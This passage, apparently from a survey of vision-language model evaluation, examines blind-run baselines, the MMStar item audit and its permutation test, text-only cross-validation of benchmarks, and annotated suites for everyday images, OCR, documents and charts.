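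| MMVP (two options) | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MathVista (multiple choice) | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, the test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, have similar raw ratios but differ widely after correcting for chance. Without the images, the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse but only about a quarter on BLINK. The 95% confidence interval for BLINK is wide (0.09 to 0.45) because the model was only 11.6 points above chance even with the images, but it does not overlap with the interval for MathVerse (0.57 to 0.74).

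The corrected ratio becomes useless when a model barely beats chance with the images, because the denominator is then close to zero. On one set of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, while chance was 26.8%. Its corrected ratio was −2.44, with an interval from about −18 to 6.5.

The corrected ratio, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without images, also depends on the choice of baseline. On HallusionBench, a yes/no test built around visual illusions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. If the answers count as free-form, chance is 0 and the ratio is 0.79, so the images seem to matter little. If chance is 50%, the ratio is −0.26, and the model does no better than chance without images. A 50% baseline makes more sense for yes/no questions, but a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell which baseline the researchers used.

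Circular evaluation makes the baseline even harder to choose. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026) uses it for the multiple-choice part of PoVisLE, a benchmark about Polish language and culture. The paper's random baseline of 0.38% assumes that a model makes a new guess each time. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode, scored 65.9% with images and 29.1% without, which gives a corrected ratio of 0.44. But the questions have a little over four options on average, so a model that sticks to the most plausible-sounding option would be right about a quarter of the time by luck. With a baseline of 25%, the corrected ratio falls to 0.10. The true value probably lies between the two, depending on how consistently the model guesses.

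### MMStar and its filter

MMStar (2024) is a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, each meant to require its image. According to Brown and colleagues, its developers excluded candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. The benchmark has 250 questions in each of six categories, including coarse and fine-grained perception, mathematics, and science and technology.

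The filter worked well by the usual standard, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores at chance on MMStar without the images, as does Qwen2-7B, a text-only model that Brown and colleagues tested. Later projects such as DatBench have searched many more benchmarks for questions that can be answered without the image. Such a filter can only remove questions that the language models of its time could answer, so a stronger model may still answer some of the remaining ones without the images.

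Degtiarev and colleagues audited MMStar item by item in October 2026. They ran three models on it, with and without images: InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano. They then applied six detectors that they had added to VLMEvalKit. Each detector is a script that looks for one kind of fault in the saved answers or in the questions:

| Detector | What it compares | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
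| Visual dependency | Accuracy on each item with and without the image | Items on which the image adds nothing |
| Consensus error | The models' majority answer and the reference | Wrong reference answers |
| Fleiss' kappa agreement | The models' answers with one another | Ambiguous items |
| Correctness agreement | Which models get each item right | Items that are too easy, too hard or poor at separating models |
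| Answer-option distribution | The positions of the right answers | A letter that is right too often |
| Distractor similarity | The options with one another | Near-duplicate options |

Only the visual-dependency detector needs a blind run. For each question, it compares the three models' average result with the image to their average without it. Each average can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Degtiarev and colleagues found that the two averages were equal, meaning no gain from the image, for 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%).

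### The shuffling test

Some of these ties are coincidences, which helps explain why they make up as much as one fifth of a benchmark that its developers filtered for dependence on the image. Suppose a single model gets 55% of the questions right with images and 25% without, and the two results are independent. Both answers are right on 0.55 × 0.25 = 13.75% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.45 × 0.75 = 33.75%, so the results match on 47.5% of the questions by chance. Coincidences still happen with three models, but less often because more averages are possible.

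Degtiarev and colleagues estimated the number of coincidences with a permutation test, which works as follows:

1. Keep the results with images as they are.
2. Shuffle the blind results across questions, so that question 1 might get the blind results of question 874. Move the results of all three models together.
3. Count the questions on which the average with the image equals the shuffled blind average.
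4. Repeat this 999 times with new random shuffles, and take the average count.
5. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones.

The shuffle preserves each model's overall blind accuracy and the models' tendency to be right or wrong together. It breaks only the link between a question's result with the image and its result without it, so any effect in the real data beyond what appears in the shuffled data must come from that link.

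The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of the questions on average, compared with 20.2% in the real data. The excess is 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions. None of the 999 shuffles reached 20.2%, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. The excess is very unlikely to be luck, but it is small. Most of the 20.2% would be expected from three models with these accuracies.

On 164 of the 303 questions that showed no gain from the image, all three models were wrong both with and without it, so a lack of gain does not mean that the models could answer from the text. These questions may be too hard for such small models, or their reference answers may be wrong. All three models answered correctly without the image on only 26 questions. On the remaining 113, one or two models were right, and the number was the same with the image as without it.

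The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), and coarse perception had none. One would expect this pattern if models sometimes used knowledge in place of the image, although Degtiarev and colleagues point out that only a review of the individual items could confirm that they did. The excess also depends on which models are included. Without GPT-5 nano, the share of ties rises to 34.4% and the excess to 7.7 points.

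The consensus detector flagged 134 questions on which every model whose answer the script could read picked the same option, which differed from the reference answer. The reference answers could be wrong, but models also often make the same mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 questions as candidates for human review. An earlier version of their script found only 12 because it filled in missing model answers with the reference answer.

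Degtiarev and colleagues also tried the audit on HallusionBench, whose yes/no items are labeled by how much they depend on the image. Ranking the items by their measured gain from the image predicted these labels no better than chance. They conclude that their detectors are not yet suitable for yes/no tests.

### Blind runs with written answers

Blind scores can be much lower when models write out their answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) took 540 images with their original questions from 21 benchmarks, including tests of text reading, charts and spatial reasoning. Six open-weight models answered 40–69% of these questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it, as judged by an LLM that compared each answer with the reference.

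The contrast with GPT-4o's 52.3% on MMMU is large, but the tests and models differ. A model has almost no chance of guessing a number on a receipt, but about a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer to a typical MMMU question. General knowledge also helps more on a college exam than in reading a sign. The six models are small, with 4 to 11 billion parameters. Singla and colleagues did not run the larger proprietary models blind, for budget reasons, so the result does not show how much those models could answer from text alone.

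Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions about each image. In one version, it saw only the image, without the original question. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on this version. Without the image, it scored 5.2% and 3.0%, so the image added 44.6 points on the original questions but only 7.0 on the new ones. The model scored so low on the new questions even with the image that the gap could not exceed 10.0 points, so the smaller gap does not show that these questions depend less on the image. A small gap can mean that the image is unnecessary or that the model cannot use it.

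Guo and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on Humanity's Sixth Sense. With the image or video, it answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the image or video, it scored 6.6% overall, with 11.7% on the video questions and 2.4% on the image questions.

The model had three attempts at each question, which helps to separate knowledge from luck. If the text is enough to work out an answer, the model should be right nearly every time. GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three blind attempts, while it passed 67 at least once. These numbers are close to what coin flips would produce. If the model guessed on 77 two-way questions and the other tasks were impossible, it would pass about 67 at least once and about 10 on all three attempts. Many of the successes were on two-way questions, such as whether a rower passed in front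 of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" on its first attempt and was wrong on the other two.

### What a model can learn without the image

A blind run measures what a model can already answer without the image. Brown and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a benchmark may also contain patterns that a model could learn. For example, the right answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2. Among CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer to 60 of the 64 that include them, and bookcases are the right answer to none of the 42 that include them.

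They propose that designers train a text-only model on their own test set before releasing it. The method is called five-fold cross-validation:

1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train the model on the text and answers of four parts, without any images.
3. Test it on the fifth part, also without images.
4. Repeat this until each part has been the test part once.

The model never trains on the questions on which it is tested. If its score rises, it has learned patterns that hold across the whole test. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B and measured the average probability that it gave to the right option, or, for questions with numerical answers, how close its answer was:

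| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind run could not have found the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar, because the untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, almost the same as on MMStar. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on those questions and by 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, a model can answer many questions without the image but learns little from patterns in the questions, so Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's blind success there mostly to knowledge from its earlier training. In plain accuracy, though, Qwen2-7B gained 5.4 points on MMMU, about as much as on MMStar.

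A real model never trains on the answers to the test, so these scores do not show how well any model will do. But developers often train on questions generated from the same templates as the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions for VSI-Bench. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points, and its blind score rose by 18.8. Without the blind run, the 20.4-point gain would have looked like a large improvement in spatial reasoning.

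They then used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to predict from text. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The cleaned version has a different mix of question types, so its scores are not comparable with those on the original.

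Ye and colleagues removed the images from training but kept them in the test. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Accuracy on new problems rose by 23.8 points when training included the real images, by 12.5 points when every training image was a gray canvas, and by 13.7 points when there were no training images at all. For a larger model with seven billion parameters, training on gray canvases achieved 78% of the gain from real images.

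When Ye and colleagues also removed the images from the test, no version gained more than five points, so the models still needed the images to benefit from training. A model can thus get better at using images without learning from any, perhaps because training improves its reasoning or how it gives answers. A higher visual score after training is not enough to show that the model's visual perception has improved, even if the score collapses without the images.

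To check whether this was inevitable, they made training problems that require the image. Each shows a set of labelled points, and a typical task is to give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. Thirty training steps on the real images raised a model's accuracy on new scenes from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training on gray canvases produced almost no gain, so what the model learns depends heavily on whether the training questions can be answered without the image.

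### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer without an image scores zero on that item, while one that guesses scores at chance or better. In the MMStar audit, the script could not read an answer in 67.5% of GPT-5 nano's blind outputs, 20.5% of InternVL3-8B's and 1.1% of Ristretto-3B's. With images, the share was 10.3% for GPT-5 nano and zero for the other two. A model that refuses two thirds of four-option questions and guesses on the rest gets about 8%, compared with 25% for one that always guesses. It would look more dependent on the image, even if neither model can beat chance without it.

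On PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.4% without images and GPT-5.4 scored 24.0%. With images, they scored nearly the same, at 61.3% and 62.5%. Refusals are a likely reason for the gap without images, but Claude Sonnet 5 may also have guessed less consistently across the rotations of circular evaluation, which would lower its score too.

Blind scores also depend on the prompt. In their blind run, Guo and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to admit when it lacked information rather than guess, so its score of 6.6% reflects how readily it guesses as well as how often its guesses are correct. A prompt that demanded an answer might have produced a higher score. Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so they may also have underestimated what GPT-4o knows about MMMU. A blind score is easier to interpret if researchers also report how often the model refused and its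 accuracy on the questions it answered.

### What the gap does not reveal

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. On 5.0% of MMStar's questions, the three models were on average more accurate without the image than with it. If they had ignored the images, their answers should have been the same in both runs, apart from random variation. The images evidently changed some answers, sometimes for the worse.

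A more direct way to check whether a model uses an image is to change the image and keep the question. Ye and colleagues built 1,200 pairs of images that differ in one fact, such as the position of a point, so that the same question has two different answers. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that doesn't use the images gives the same answer twice and scores zero. VQA v2 similarly pairs photographs that have different answers to the same question.

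Even on these pairs, a blind run does not show which visual ability a model lacks. The pairs cover three tasks: reading a value from a table, finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate, and reading the coordinate of a point marked by an arrow. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 86.7% of the table pairs, 45.5% of the named-point pairs and 32.0% of the marked-point pairs. Without the images, it scored zero on all three, so the blind run shows that each task needs the image but does not distinguish the model's best task from its worst.

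A model may also be able to answer from the image without needing the question. Kołos and colleagues tested this on PoVisLE by removing the question and keeping the image and the answer options, the reverse of a blind run. Claude Sonnet 5 got 53.0% of the multiple-choice items right, about eight percentage points less than with the question. Apparently, choosing the option that best matched the image was often enough. A blind test would not flag such an item, because the model needs the image, but a correct answer does not show that the model understood the question.

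Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label the causes of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. It attributed 53% to errors in perceiving what the scene shows, 41% to errors about what the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning. The labels are one model's judgement, based on the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, so they are less reliable than a test designed to separate these causes. Such a test needs items that people have written or checked for a particular ability, such as reading a sign or counting the objects in a photograph.

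## Annotated suites for everyday images and text reading

An annotated suite is a set of items that people have written or checked for one ability, such as counting the objects in a photograph or reading a receipt. Its designers make seven decisions, and each one affects what the score means:

1. Define the ability. "Reading receipts" could mean copying out all the text, finding the total, or checking that the prices add up to it.
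2. Choose the images. Clean scans are easier to read than photographs of crumpled paper in poor light.
3. Write the questions. People can write them one by one, or a program can generate them from a description of each image.
4. Fix the form of the answer. A list of options lets models guess, while free text needs a more forgiving scoring rule.
5. Collect reference answers. Asking several people costs more than asking one, but it shows which questions are ambiguous.
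6. Choose the metric, such as soft accuracy, ANLS or IoU.
7. Give the test to people. If they score 85%, a model with 84% has little left to gain, and many of the remaining errors are probably faults in the questions.

### Questions about photographs

VQA v2 (2017) tests whether a model uses the image or guesses a likely answer from the question. A worker saw a photograph with a question and its answer, such as "Is the umbrella upside down?" and "yes", and looked through 24 similar photographs for one where the same question has a different answer. Ten people then answered the question for the new photograph, and their answers are the references for soft accuracy.

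A model that ignores the photographs gets no credit if researchers score whole pairs, but about half the credit under the usual average over single items. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that models could answer over 70% of VQA v2's questions without the image, which is more than one model should manage on complete pairs. One possible reason is that several models took part. If one always says "yes" and another always says "no", each yes/no question gets a correct answer from one of them, even though neither used the image.

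GQA (2019) uses a program to generate questions from scene graphs, in which people have recorded the objects in each photograph, their attributes and the relations between them. If a graph includes a red apple to the left of a bowl, the program can produce "What colour is the fruit to the left of the bowl?" It also records the steps to the answer: find the bowl, find the fruit to its left, report the colour. Researchers can use these records to see whether a model fails more often as the number of steps grows. They can also look for contradictions, since a model that answers "red" should answer "yes" when asked whether there is a red fruit to the left of the bowl. The main weakness is that a graph can be incomplete. If the person who made it left out a green pear that is also to the left of the bowl, the question has two right answers but the test accepts only one.

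People answer about 89% of GQA's questions correctly. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compared model designs, and the best 7-billion-parameter model trained for it reached 65%.

RealWorldQA, which xAI released in 2024, has just over 700 questions about everyday photographs, many of them taken from cars. The questions cover distances, directions and positions, and have short answers that are easy to check. A model that names every object in a street but misjudges which car is closer will do badly. Because the test is small, the 95% margin of error is about three points at a true score of 80%, so it cannot rank models whose scores are close together.

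Counting tests also need to prevent models from scoring well by guessing small numbers, which are much more common in photographs than large ones. CountBench has 540 images from the web, 60 for each number from two to ten, so a model that always answers "two" scores 11%. The correct caption for each image states the number of objects, and the wrong captions differ only in that number, so recognizing the objects doesn't help a model choose. TallyQA separates simple questions, which only require finding objects ("How many dogs are there?"), from complex ones with a condition ("How many dogs are lying down?"). A model that finds the dogs but overlooks the condition does well only on the simple questions.

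Current models still make many mistakes on questions about images. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,500 questions taken from existing broad benchmarks and checked by hand. On the 300 that test perception, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B each scored 74.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 67.7%. There is no human score for comparison, so ambiguous questions may explain some of the errors.

### Questions about text in images

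Three widely used sets ask questions whose answers depend on text in the image:

| Set | Images | Questions | Metric | Error that it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Photographs with signs, labels and other text | 5,000 | Soft accuracy | Recognizing an object without reading what is written on it |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 5,349 | ANLS | Reading the page correctly but answering from the wrong line |
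| InfographicVQA | Infographics with text, graphics and charts | 2,801 | ANLS | Finding only one of the pieces of text that the answer combines |

The question counts come from *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which also found that the official scripts reject many acceptable answers. One TextVQA item asks for the price of bananas per kilogram. A model can recognize the bananas and estimate their price, but the reference answer, $11.98, appears only on the sign.

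DocVQA is saturated. People score 98.1 on it, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, scores 96.1. But the scans are mostly upright and legible. When Fu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) rotated the images for *OCRBench v2*, InternVL3-14B's score fell from 90.9% to 35.2%. A high score on a saturated set therefore shows that a model can handle that set's particular images, but the model can lose most of that score after a change that would hardly trouble a human reader.

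*OCRBench* (2023) combines five text tasks in 1,000 questions that people filtered and corrected. It, too, leaves little room for higher scores. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 873 out of 1,000, *Qianfan-OCR* (2026), a document model, scores 880, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 896. The margin of error for each score is about 19 points, so the scores barely distinguish these models. Different toolkits also report different scores for the same model.

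### The eight abilities of OCRBench v2

Fu and colleagues built OCRBench v2 because the older sets had become too easy and tested too few tasks. They took images from 81 existing datasets and added some of their own. The benchmark has 10,000 questions, 7,400 in English and 2,600 in Chinese, on images from 31 kinds of scene, including receipts, street signs, phone screenshots, chemical formulas and CAPTCHAs. Coverage is uneven, with 1,238 images of schematic diagrams but only 31 of menus. At a true score of 70%, the margin of error for menus alone would be about 16 points, so the benchmark doesn't have enough data to give a separate score for each of the 31 scenes.

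The questions cover 23 tasks grouped into eight abilities, and each task has its own prompt. When the answer must be a table or a list of fields, the prompt includes an example of the format, so that models lose fewer points for misunderstanding the instructions. When the answer is a location, the prompt specifies coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Fu and colleagues then reviewed every question by hand and corrected errors in about 1% of the annotations.

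Separate tasks need separate metrics. For extracting fields, such as the date and total on a receipt, the metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's fields that are right) and recall (the share of the reference fields that it found). If the reference has five fields and the model returns four, three of them right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. For converting a table into HTML or another structured format, which researchers call parsing, the metric is TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity. It treats both tables as trees of rows and cells and counts the edits that turn one into the other:

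TEDS = 1 − edits / number of nodes in the larger tree.

A model that leaves out four nodes of a 20-node table scores 0.8.

The eight scores vary widely within a single model. On the English questions, InternVL3-14B scored 89.0 for extracting fields and 67.3 for transcription, but 38.4 for parsing, 36.9 for locating a given piece of text and 11.2 for text spotting (finding and transcribing all the text in an image). Its average of 52.6 was the highest among the 18 models in the main comparison. GPT-4o scored 77.5 for extraction and 0 for spotting.

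A score of 0 could mean that the task is impossible, so it helps to compare VLMs with other systems. Fu and colleagues ran older, specialized programs on two of the tasks. On transcribing cropped images of text, the best of these programs scored 62.4% and GPT-4o scored 74.1%. On spotting, the best specialized program, TESTR, scored 51.8, while the best VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 13.5. The specialized programs had an advantage because they were trained on Total-Text, one of the four datasets that supplied the spotting images. Even so, the task is clearly feasible, and VLMs of that time were much worse at it than at plain transcription.

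Fu and colleagues also photographed or collected 1,500 new images, which they keep private so that developers cannot train on them. They conclude that the public and private sets show the same trends. The broad pattern is the same, but individual scores can differ a lot. For transcribing Chinese text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.3 on the public set and 24.4 on the private set, while GPT-4o scored 21.6 and 41.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have seen some of the public datasets in training, or the private set may contain different kinds of Chinese text. Either way, a single ability score from the public set is a less reliable guide to performance on new images than the overall pattern.

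### Five document tasks in 2026

*CC-OCR* is a suite of 7,058 items in ten languages, with separate tracks for reading text in varied scenes, reading text in many languages, parsing documents and extracting fields. Parts of it are nearly saturated. The nine-billion-parameter model in *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) scores 94.0 on extracting fields, but only 71.7 on parsing.

In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the suite around documents. They removed traffic signs, memes, and items that even small models answered reliably. To find wrong reference answers, they used a consensus check like the one in the MMStar audit, followed by a manual review. They also added documents on which models had failed in real use. The 7,093 items are therefore harder than ordinary documents, so a score of 70 does not mean that a model would get 30% of ordinary documents wrong.

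The suite has separate scores for transcribing text, parsing it into a structured format, locating it, extracting fields and answering questions. Seven of the 17 models scored as follows. The last column is the mean of the four scores other than locating:

| Model | Transcribing | Parsing | Locating | Extracting | Answering | Average | Average without locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92.9 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
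| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 67.1 | 88.7 | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 83.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 66.5 | 37.1 | 69.4 | 84.0 | 70.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9 | 58.6 | 47.1 | 62.6 | 84.6 | 67.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 63.7 | 41.2 | 63.5 | 78.6 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 2.6 | 67.1 | 86.8 | 60.9 | 75.5 |

Peng and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.8's average as 65.39, the same number as its parsing score. The mean of its five scores is 60.9.

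The overall ranking depends mostly on how well models locate text. Gemini 3.1 Pro is sixth of the 17 models, more than six points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, but without the locating task it is first by a fraction of a point. Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions about documents almost as well as Qwen3.7-Plus but scores 2.6 for locating text. That score is suspiciously low, and Peng and colleagues note that some models find the right region but give its coordinates in the wrong format. Several of the paper's authors work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models lead mainly because of this task, though that doesn't make the result wrong. A buyer who never needs coordinates should ignore the overall ranking.

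Models can be compared within a column, but scores can't be compared across columns because each column has its own metric. Transcription uses an F1 score that counts matching pieces of text regardless of their order, so a model that reads straight across a two-column page can still score well. Short answers to questions get full credit if they contain the reference answer. Parsing and extraction also require the right structure, so some of the 20-point gap between answering questions and extracting fields may come from stricter scoring.

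None of the models that now lead the MMMU-Pro leaderboards is among the 17, so today's best scores may well be higher.

A model can also be good at one of these tasks and very poor at the others. dots.ocr, a small model for converting pages into structured text, scores 80.6 on clean pages in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), close to the best specialized systems there. *Qianfan-OCR* reports that dots.ocr scores only 19.6 on the English part of OCRBench v2, while the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B scores 60.7. Most of OCRBench v2 tests tasks other than page conversion, so the low score is weak evidence of how well dots.ocr reads.

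### Receipts, stamps and bad photographs

Peng and colleagues also report scores for ten types of document. Qwen3.7-Plus ranges from 86.4 on books to 68.6 on handwriting. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same on books (86.6) but only 44.3 on receipts, where Qwen3.7-Plus scores 72.4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.5 on screenshots and 37.6 on medical documents. An accountant and a hospital would therefore rank these models differently. Some of the variation may come from the tasks, though. If more of the receipt items involve locating text, models that are bad at locating text will seem bad at receipts.

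The quality of the image matters as well. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* compares systems on clean pages, digitally degraded pages and real-world pages:

| System | Clean | Degraded | Real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTu-Parsing | 81.2 | 76.6 | 59.2 |
| dots.ocr | 80.6 | 71.9 | 59.8 |
| FireRed-OCR | 79.1 | 78.6 | 60.7 |
| GLM-OCR | 76.0 | 69.6 | 65.4 |

GLM-OCR ranks last of these four on clean pages and first on real-world ones. FireRed-OCR loses almost nothing from digital degradation but 18 points on real-world pages, so artificial blur and noise were a poor test of real conditions. Clean-page scores are more relevant to a company that scans its documents properly, and real-world scores to one whose customers send phone photos.

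Rare kinds of text cause similar drops. Fu and colleagues found that InternVL3-14B read 79.1% of common text correctly but only 46.7% of rare kinds, such as partly hidden words and the dot-matrix print on some packaging.

### What a grouped suite showed about model design

Developers can also use a grouped suite to choose between designs. Karamcheti and colleagues collected 12 existing benchmarks in three groups. Four contain open-ended questions about images (VQA v2, GQA, TextVQA and VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people asking about their own photographs). Four require the model to locate an object. The last four are "challenge" sets: TallyQA for counting, VSR for spatial relations, POPE for hallucinated objects, and AI2D for diagrams. The researchers then trained many VLMs, each differing from a standard design in one respect.

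One experiment concerned the image encoder. The standard design used CLIP, an encoder that learned from pairs of images and captions. Karamcheti and colleagues combined it with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, in the hope that this would add spatial detail. The means below are plain averages of the published scores:

| Benchmarks | CLIP | CLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2, GQA and VizWiz | 65.8 | 64.9 |
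| TextVQA | 49.7 | 15.7 |
| Four location sets | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| Four challenge sets | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| All 12 | 60.9 | 59.6 |

The overall average fell by only 1.3 points. Karamcheti and colleagues put the benchmarks on a common scale before averaging and found no significant change either (p = 0.37). Yet the new model was clearly better at locating objects and had lost two thirds of its score on reading text. As in the Cambrian-1 experiment, the overall average did not show the trade-off. Even the average of the four open-question sets would be misleading, because three of them hardly changed.

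The loss depended on which encoders were combined. When Karamcheti and colleagues added DINOv2 to SigLIP, another encoder that learned from captions, the TextVQA score fell only from 54.9 to 52.2, and the score on RefCOCO, one of the location sets, rose from 61.4 to 73.9. They used this pair in their final models.

Image preparation produced another trade-off. Many photographs are not square, but the encoder needs a square input. Cropping the edges instead of adding blank borders raised the TextVQA score from 44.5 to 48.8 but lowered the RefCOCO score from 64.1 to 54.3. This is probably because cropping leaves the remaining text larger and easier to read, but removes some of the objects the model has to locate.

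Separate scores can also show that a test isn't working. More than a dozen of the models scored exactly 51.47% on VSR, whose questions are all true or false. Always giving the more common answer produces that score, so these models had almost certainly learned to do that. An average would hide this problem, because 51.47% would be counted as a weak but real ability.

These models are from 2024 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the best encoder may be different today.

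### Reading, locating and reasoning in one answer

A model that gives the wrong total for a photographed receipt may have misread a digit, taken the number from the wrong line or added the prices incorrectly, but it scores zero on the item in each case. Peng and colleagues describe reading errors, such as replacing a character with one of similar shape, and errors in which the model reads a value correctly but assigns it to the wrong field. The extraction score counts both as wrong fields.

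Correct answers are ambiguous too. One OCRBench v2 task requires both an answer and its location in the image. InternVL3-14B answered correctly 78.3% of the time, but the average IoU of its boxes was only 12.9%. These scores show that the model cannot reliably point to its evidence, but they don't show why. It may have read the right words without being able to express their position in coordinates, and it may have worked out some answers from other parts of the image.

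Liu and colleagues isolated one of these skills by giving models each VISTA-Bench question twice, once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words. Both versions require the same knowledge and reasoning, so a lower score on the pictures must come from processing the words as an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points, from 81.9 to 80.3, and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7, from 69.5 to 57.8. Larger models did not always lose less. InternVL3.5, with 241 billion parameters, lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL, with seven billion, lost 0.3.

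Ordinary annotated documents don't allow such a comparison. Peng and colleagues labelled every item with ten properties, including lighting, layout and writing style, and estimated the effect of each while controlling for the others, the task and the type of document. They found, for example, that Claude Opus 4.8 does markedly worse on documents with smears or stamps. Users can therefore decide which documents to check by hand. But a stamp may hide some digits, add text that the model confuses with the rest, or be more common on forms that are difficult for other reasons. To find out which, a researcher would need the same page with and without the stamp.

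## Annotated suites for charts

It is easier to test a single skill with a chart than with a photographed document, because anyone with the data can redraw the chart with one feature changed, such as the values printed on the bars. However, most chart suites collect finished charts from websites and papers, so their designers have to use the questions to separate skills.

### Five things a chart question can require

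Suppose a bar chart shows the yearly sales of two shops, North and South, from 2020 to 2023. The vertical axis has labels at 0, 25, 50 and 75, and the bars have no values printed on them.

| Skill | Example question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a label | Which shop has the blue bars? | Find the legend and read the name |
| Estimating a value | What were North's sales in 2020? | Judge the height of a bar between two axis labels |
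| Comparing series | In how many years did South sell more than North? | Match the bars to the shops and compare heights |
| Calculating | By what percentage did North's sales rise from 2020 to 2023? | Make two estimates and divide |
| Judging a trend | Which shop's sales grew more steadily? | Look at the overall shape |

*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division, into textual and visual reasoning. Textual reasoning means reading printed text and doing anything that a text-only language model could then do with it. Visual reasoning means drawing an inference that is easier to see than to put into words. Estimates and trends are visual. A comparison can be either, since a model can notice that one bar is taller or write down both values and compare them.

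A chart question does not determine the method a model uses to answer it. Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that in 16% of them the model had missed the visual shortcut, often because it tried to extract exact values not printed on the chart.

### One wrong answer with two causes

In the example chart, North sold 40 units in 2020 and 60 in 2023, so sales rose by (60 − 40)/40 = 50%. Model 1 misreads the 2020 bar as 45 and calculates (60 − 45)/45 = 33%. Model 2 reads both bars correctly but divides by 2023 sales instead of 2020 sales, which gives (60 − 40)/60 = 33%. Both models give the same wrong answer and score zero.

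Two further questions tell them apart:

| Question | Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were North's sales in 2020? | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Sales rose from 40 to 60. By what percentage? | 50% | 50% | 33% |

If Model 1 regularly makes mistakes in estimating and Model 2 in calculating, a suite that scores the two skills separately would give each model a low score for the skill it gets wrong.

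Small reading errors can grow in a calculation. Suppose a chart shows a rise from 40 to 60, an increase of 50%. A model that reads the first bar as 42 is within the 5% that relaxed accuracy allows, but it then calculates an increase of 18/42 = 43%, which is outside the accepted range of 47.5% to 52.5%.

### Why ChartQA stopped separating models

ChartQA consists entirely of bar, line and pie charts from the statistics site Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Humans wrote half of the 2,500 test questions, and the rest are machine-generated.

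For the human-written half, crowdworkers wrote questions that needed at least two mathematical or logical operations, or that referred to a visual feature such as the colour of a bar. A second worker answered each question, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. In a sample of 300 of these questions, 76% involved several operations and 13% asked only for a value.

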